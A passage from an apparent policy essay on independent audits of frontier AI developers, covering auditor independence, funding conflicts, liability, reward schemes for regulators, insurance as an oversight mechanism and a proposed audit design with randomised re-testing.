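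Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules for both people and firms. A lead auditor may not directly hold shares in the company being audited, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on the other side. Audit firms should keep consulting separate, accept no fee that depends on the result and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may need a higher cap because it has so few developers. In the earlier reputation model, even a 15% cap is safe only if a false pass has at least a 15% chance of being discovered.

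Brundage and colleagues insist only at level 3 that the money come from somebody other than the audited company. Developers could therefore still pay for their own audits at the levels available in early 2026. Brundage and colleagues disliked this and wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but they didn't choose one because there was so little evidence on which works best.

The shortage of assessors explains some of these compromises. They estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. A long waiting period would exclude many of the people who know most about the models, so they would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical tasks led by someone else. They also suggest training academics as assessors, since academics are a larger group with fewer ties to industry.

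The rules draw on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes AVERI and METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It is also lax about family ties, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A stricter disclosure form could fix most of these. But Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back, and no disclosure form can prevent that. Preventing it would require a law that gives the assigned assessor access without the developer's consent.

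Donations don't make evaluators fully independent either. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close ties between the forum's members, AI companies and effective altruism charities. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the insurance start-up AIUC, sits on METR's board. The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. An evaluator that relies on a few donors risks losing much of its funding if it upsets them. These ties don't show that anyone softened a finding, however, and METR has openly criticised Anthropic.

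One safeguard is to use more than one assessor. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories called on frontier developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. If two assessors disagreed about a risk, readers would see both estimates, and the developer couldn't hire only the more optimistic one. But this would take twice as many assessors, who are already scarce.

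### Raising the price of a mistake

Victims could sue an assessor that missed an obvious danger. The PIP litigation shows how slowly this can work, and frontier AI could cause more damage than an assessor can pay for. An audit firm with $20 million of assets loses no more from a $10 billion claim than from a $20 million one. Brundage and colleagues also fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where the possible damages are far larger than the fee.

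Safe harbors would protect auditors from lawsuits if they work in good faith and follow professional standards, as long as victims still have somebody to sue. The danger is that auditors would then check only what the standard requires. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

A regulator could also take away a bad auditor's licence. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could attract experts by paying more than a government agency does.

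The accounting board's recent results show that inspections need checking too. The share of inspected audits with deficiencies fell sharply at the four largest firms between the 2024 and 2025 cycles. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. If outsiders can't tell which, auditors may conclude that they can relax.

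Rewards are an alternative to punishment, but they can easily backfire. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market of private regulators like the one Hadfield and Clark proposed. They used evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually adopt the strategies with the highest payoffs, and compared two kinds of reward. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

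Bounties fail because developers learn how thoroughly each regulator checks and behave safely only under the thorough ones. A thorough regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Suppose the bounty is $1 million, thorough testing costs an extra $200,000, and the government has a 25% chance of finding anything a careless regulator missed.

| Reward | Thorough regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
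|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −$200,000 | $0 |
| Vigilant incentive | $800,000 | $750,000 |

Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator earns only slightly more than a careless one. If the government's chance of finding a missed fault fell below 20%, the careless regulator would earn more. For the incentive to work, the government therefore has to repeat some of the regulators' checks. It would also have to discourage false alarms, or regulators could protect their reward by reporting every conceivable fault.

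### Making an insurer do the checking

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing developer-hired verifiers with insurers. The government would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and would check that insurers could pay, but it wouldn't have to judge whether any model was safe.

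The insurer would assess the developer's risk itself or hire specialists to do it. It would set the premium using evidence such as the model's training compute, its test results and how the developer deploys it. It would charge more when a risk was unclear, which would give developers a reason to be open. It could also require safety measures as a condition of cover, monitor the developer during the year and reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new training run.

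Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, as proof that private certification can work. Weil argues that its history favours insurance, because fire insurers backed it in 1894, when they were losing money on buildings that burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because buyers are usually the people at risk. That isn't the case when a frontier model attacks a stranger's computers. Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Car insurers fund it to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because they pay when a driver injures somebody else.

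The developer would still choose its insurer, but a lenient insurer would pay for its mistakes. Developers could still shop for the lowest premium, which would come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win business. Insurance can also make a developer careless, since somebody else pays for the damage. Trout's test is whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

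Catastrophes are the biggest problem with relying on insurers. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and a developer has a 4% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The smaller harm costs the insurer an average of $20 million a year. The larger one costs society an average of $1 billion a year but the insurer only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that halved the chance of a catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer.

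Weil accepts this limit and would have the government monitor the largest risks. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and would be liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of one another's disasters, and courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. Weil adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better protection against theft of a model, often reduce the chance of a catastrophe too. That is true of security, but a precaution that keeps a model from helping someone build a biological weapon might prevent almost no ordinary claims.

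Trout disagrees and would aim the insurance at catastrophes, because the market already disciplines developers for many smaller failures. A law would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Trout works for AIUC, whose co-founder also argues for a mutual of frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). Members would review one another's incidents, and they would have a reason to be strict. If six members shared losses equally, the other five would pay five-sixths of the damage a careless member caused. But all six would also benefit from weak public rules and a low estimate of the danger.

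Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful that insurance can manage the risks of developing frontier models, and expect it to help mainly with the use of AI in business. Their position is stronger for now, because insurers have so little data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data. Cyber insurers also lacked data at first. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, they began mostly with data breaches, because state laws required companies to report those, while companies kept many other attacks secret. Insurers later collected their own claims data, but attackers kept changing their methods.

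A database can't supply figures for disasters that have never happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would force insurers to state their assumptions. But as with verifiers' safety records, a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether those assumptions were right.

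Insurers also face the risk that so many companies rely on the same few models that one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes this danger. Even an insurer with a thousand customers may be exposed to the failure of a single developer's models.

### One design for a frontier developer

The parts above combine into a yearly audit at level 2. Suppose a law covers six very large developers and assigns jobs to different bodies wherever a single body doing them all could hide its own mistakes.

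| Job | Who does it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | A federal clearinghouse | It draws the lead auditor at random from a public list for a three-year term. The developer can object only to a proven conflict of interest |
| Pay | All six developers, through a compulsory levy | The clearinghouse pays a fixed fee of $2 million and holds back half until the re-tests are finished |
| Re-test | A government AI institute | It repeats a random quarter of the tests on a saved copy of the model, and sometimes plants a fault |
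| Publish | The clearinghouse | It publishes a redacted report, any refusal of access and any audit that ended early |
| Sanction | The Commerce Department | It gets the full report, and can fine the developer, restrict the model or revoke the auditor's licence |

If the re-tests and planted faults cost another $500,000 per developer and administration cost the same, the system would cost $3 million a year per developer, or $18 million a year in total. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would pay less than 0.1% of that for the system. Finding enough qualified people would be harder than finding the money. With three firms on the list, each would audit two developers, and the draw would offer little variety. The clearinghouse could start by letting specialists from universities and accounting firms join the lead auditor's team.

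The developer would lose its power to choose, pay or dismiss the auditor, and would struggle to hide a bad report. It could still offer the auditor a job, so the law should ban auditors from working for a developer for at least a year after auditing it. An insurer could read the full report and set the developer's premium accordingly, but the design doesn't depend on insurers.

Its weakest point is the institute that does the re-tests. Suppose a careless auditor saves $200,000 and misses a fault that shows up in only one test. If the institute repeats a quarter of the tests, the auditor has a 25% chance of losing the $1 million held back, an expected loss of $250,000, which is more than she saved. If budget cuts halve the number of re-tests, her expected loss falls to $125,000, and she comes out ahead by being careless. The institute could also be using the same immature methods as the auditor.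 Both would then miss the same danger, and the auditor would collect her full fee. Britain's institute could repeat a few of the tests each year to check that the American one was still finding faults, if the US government would let a foreign government examine the models.
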